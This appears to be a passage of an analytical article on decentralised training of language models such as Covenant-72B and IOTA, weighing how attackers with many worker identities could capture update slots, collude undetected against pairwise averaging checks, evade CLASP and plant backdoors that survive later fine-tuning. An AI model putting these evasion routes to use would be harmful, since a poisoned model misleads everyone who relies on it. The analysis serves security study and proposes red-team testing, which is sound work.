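An attacker who wanted only the last 90 rounds would also have to pay rent while its workers built up their ratings. But the workers would earn rewards for honest work during that time, which could cover much of the rent.

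Eleven workers are enough only if every one of them wins one of the 20 places. With 17 honest workers competing, 11 newcomers of the same quality would win about eight places on average. The attacker would need 17 workers, or 136 GPUs, to expect half of the places, which would raise every figure in the table by about 55 percent. But if a joint update trained on all the assigned texts could pass the validator's checks, one set of eight GPUs might support all 11 registrations, and the cost would fall to a small fraction of these figures.

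An attacker with 11 of the 20 places could also control the scaling. If its 11 updates are all longer than the honest ones, the attacker supplies both of the middle values that determine the median length.

Even a single worker may have had more than a one-twentieth influence over parts of the model. To save bandwidth, each worker sent changes for only 64 out of every 4,096 weights per round. If workers picked weights independently, there would be a 74 percent chance that none of the other 19 sent a change for a given weight the attacker picked. Honest workers' choices probably overlap more than that, because they tend to find the same weights important, but an attacker could deliberately pick weights that others leave alone. A coordinate-wise median wouldn't help, because it would return zero for any weight for which fewer than half of the workers had sent a change, and so would discard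 most of the honest work too.

After the open run, the organisers fine-tuned the model themselves on another 14.8 billion tokens. This might have weakened a backdoor, but a backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a small pipeline often still worked after further safety training.

### Seventy registration numbers

The 70 registration numbers counted in Covenant-72B can overstate or understate the number of participants. One owner may have run several workers at once, and an owner who lost a place and returned under a different number is counted again. For example, a company with ten workers that each registered three times could account for 30 of the 70 numbers.

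Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%* reported the figure as more than 70 "independent contributors" using commodity hardware. The registration numbers don't show that the contributors were independent. A machine with eight B200s is hardly commodity hardware, though the run's internet connections were ordinary.

The total is also little help in determining who could have formed a majority at any given time, which depends on who owned the workers in each round. A typical round had about 17 workers, which could have belonged to 17 different owners or to only three. Grouping workers by the account that received their pay would link some that had the same owner, but an owner could avoid detection by using a separate account for each worker.

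### Results without a known attacker

Both runs show that strangers can train a useful language model together over the internet. Templar-1B trained for 20,000 rounds and, on three standard tests, scored within about half a percentage point of a comparison model the team trained centrally with 15 workers. It learned faster per round than the comparison model during the first half of the run, which suggests that the rewards encouraged people to process more text than the basic software required.

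Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained Meta model from 2023, scored 65.6 and 84.3 percent after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B's results are respectable for an open network, though far behind the best models of 2026.

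The runs offer much less evidence about resistance to attack. Gauntlet evidently dealt with faulty workers, since on average seven or eight active workers per round in Covenant-72B did not contribute to the update. But that group could include workers with bad connections, workers with software errors and saboteurs, and Lidin and colleagues don't break it down. They also don't report placing hostile workers in either live run to see whether Gauntlet would catch them. Their simulation for the 2025 paper had three workers, none of which was trying to deceive the validator: an ordinary one, one that processed twice as much text, and one that had fallen three rounds behind.

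Perhaps no well-funded attacker tried to corrupt these models, because there was little to gain. One might also have tried and failed, or planted a backdoor that nobody has found. A good MMLU score is compatible with all three possibilities. Researchers could learn more by secretly running, say, 12 workers under one owner in a test network, having them try to plant a harmless trigger phrase, and checking whether the finished model responds to it.

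### What other open runs check

In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model, strangers' computers generated written answers instead of weight updates. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *Intellect-2 Release* (2025) asked how the developers ensured robustness against adversarial responses. One safeguard is the sampling check, which shows whether a worker computed its answers as instructed. With this check, each identity needs computing power behind it. If every accepted answer also counts equally, ten machines have the same influence whether they use one key or ten, but an attacker with many machines can still supply many answers.

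*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a training pipeline on Bittensor in which workers may register at any time. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns each new worker to a layer of the model. The worker starts at the next full synchronisation, when all the workers on a layer share their complete weights. Simulations suggested that full synchronisations would have to happen several times an hour, so a newcomer wouldn't wait long. Validators pick workers at random, without telling them, and rerun part of their training to compare the results.

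IOTA pays a fixed amount for each batch a worker processes, so splitting hardware across several registrations doesn't change total pay, but it can increase influence over the model. Workers on the same layer combine their weights once enough of them have processed a minimum number of batches. In the basic version they take a simple mean, so every worker that reached the minimum counts equally. A machine fast enough to process ten times the minimum could therefore count up to ten times, instead of once, if it were registered as ten workers.

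Butterfly All-Reduce, the method for combining the weights, includes a check against cheating. The orchestrator cuts a layer's weights into pieces and gives one piece to each pair of workers. Both members of the pair compute the average for that piece, and a mismatch shows that one of them is wrong. Quinque and colleagues give an example with 50 workers, in which the ten deceptive ones stand out clearly because they keep disagreeing with their partners.

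They add that workers can't collude, since each one knows only which pieces it has to average. But someone who owns two workers can compare their lists and find the piece they share. Fifty workers form 1,225 pairs, each sharing one piece, and someone who owns ten workers controls both workers in 45 of those pairs. The owner could falsify those 45 pieces, or 3.7 percent of the layer, and average the workers' other pieces honestly. The two answers for each falsified piece would match, so no one would notice without recomputing the averages independently. Someone who owned 25 of the 50 workers could do this to 300 pieces, or 24 percent of the layer.

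Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, a method that sends batches along random paths through the pipeline to find workers whose batches tend to end with a high error. In a simplified simulation with five layers and five workers per layer, the bad workers were easy to spot. CLASP wasn't part of the first release, and it assumes that workers on different layers don't coordinate, though workers with a common owner can. It would also work poorly if one owner filled an entire layer. Every path would then pass through that owner's workers, so the error would be high everywhere and no single worker would stand out.

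Pluralis kept more control over Agora because it ran both the admission service and the averaging. That limited what a false identity could do, but one person could still join with many machines.

As of December 2026, the model card for *Crowd-v1*, from the newer project CrowdGPT, describes a model of about 657 million parameters that participants are supposed to train together. The published weights are still random. The card provides checksums so participants can confirm that they all have the same starting file. It describes no method for checking the updates they send back and no limit on how many identities a person may have.

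| Run or project | Who may join | Who checks the work | What one more identity requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | Anyone who registers on Bittensor | A validator; the one with the most stake published the list | A registration, and hardware good enough to rank in the top 15 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who registers on Bittensor | A validator that selected the workers | A registration and, as a rule, eight B200s |
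| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone able to generate answers | Validators that test samples | Computing power to generate answers that pass |
| IOTA | Anyone who registers on Bittensor | Validators that rerun randomly chosen work | A registration, and hardware that can process the minimum number of batches |
| Agora | Anyone with a suitable machine and a Hugging Face token | Pluralis, through its gatekeeping service | Another machine |
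| CrowdGPT | Anyone who contributes computing power | The model card names nobody | The model card sets no requirement |

Where these projects require something for each additional identity, it is mostly hardware. None of them limits how many identities one owner may have. Covenant-72B requires the most per identity and also excludes the most volunteers.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company blamed "punitive actions" by Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of keeping effective control of Bittensor while presenting it as decentralised. Dare and Steeves were co-authors of the 2025 paper on Gauntlet.

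According to Unchained, Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off the Covenant team's income by suspending emissions to its subnets. Emissions are the new tokens that Bittensor pays out. Dare also accused Steeves of selling large amounts of TAO to pressure Covenant during the dispute, and of changing the network on his own.

These claims about Steeves's conduct come from one side of a dispute. The more general complaint about control has better support, because the foundation has three keys for upgrading Bittensor. Whoever can use those keys needs no false identities and may be able to do more damage to a training run than an attacker with 88 rented GPUs.

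Covenant's run was centralised in a similar way. One validator decided whose updates counted, and the organisers changed the learning rate several times, once because fewer workers than expected had taken part. Workers who disagreed with the selection could leave, but they could not vote to change it.

The dispute came too late to affect Covenant-72B. The team had already released the finished model and intermediate versions under an open licence, so anyone with enough hardware can continue training from them. If the payments had stopped halfway through the run, the saved weights would have survived, but many workers would probably have left. An attacker could then have controlled a larger share of the remaining workers without adding any machines.
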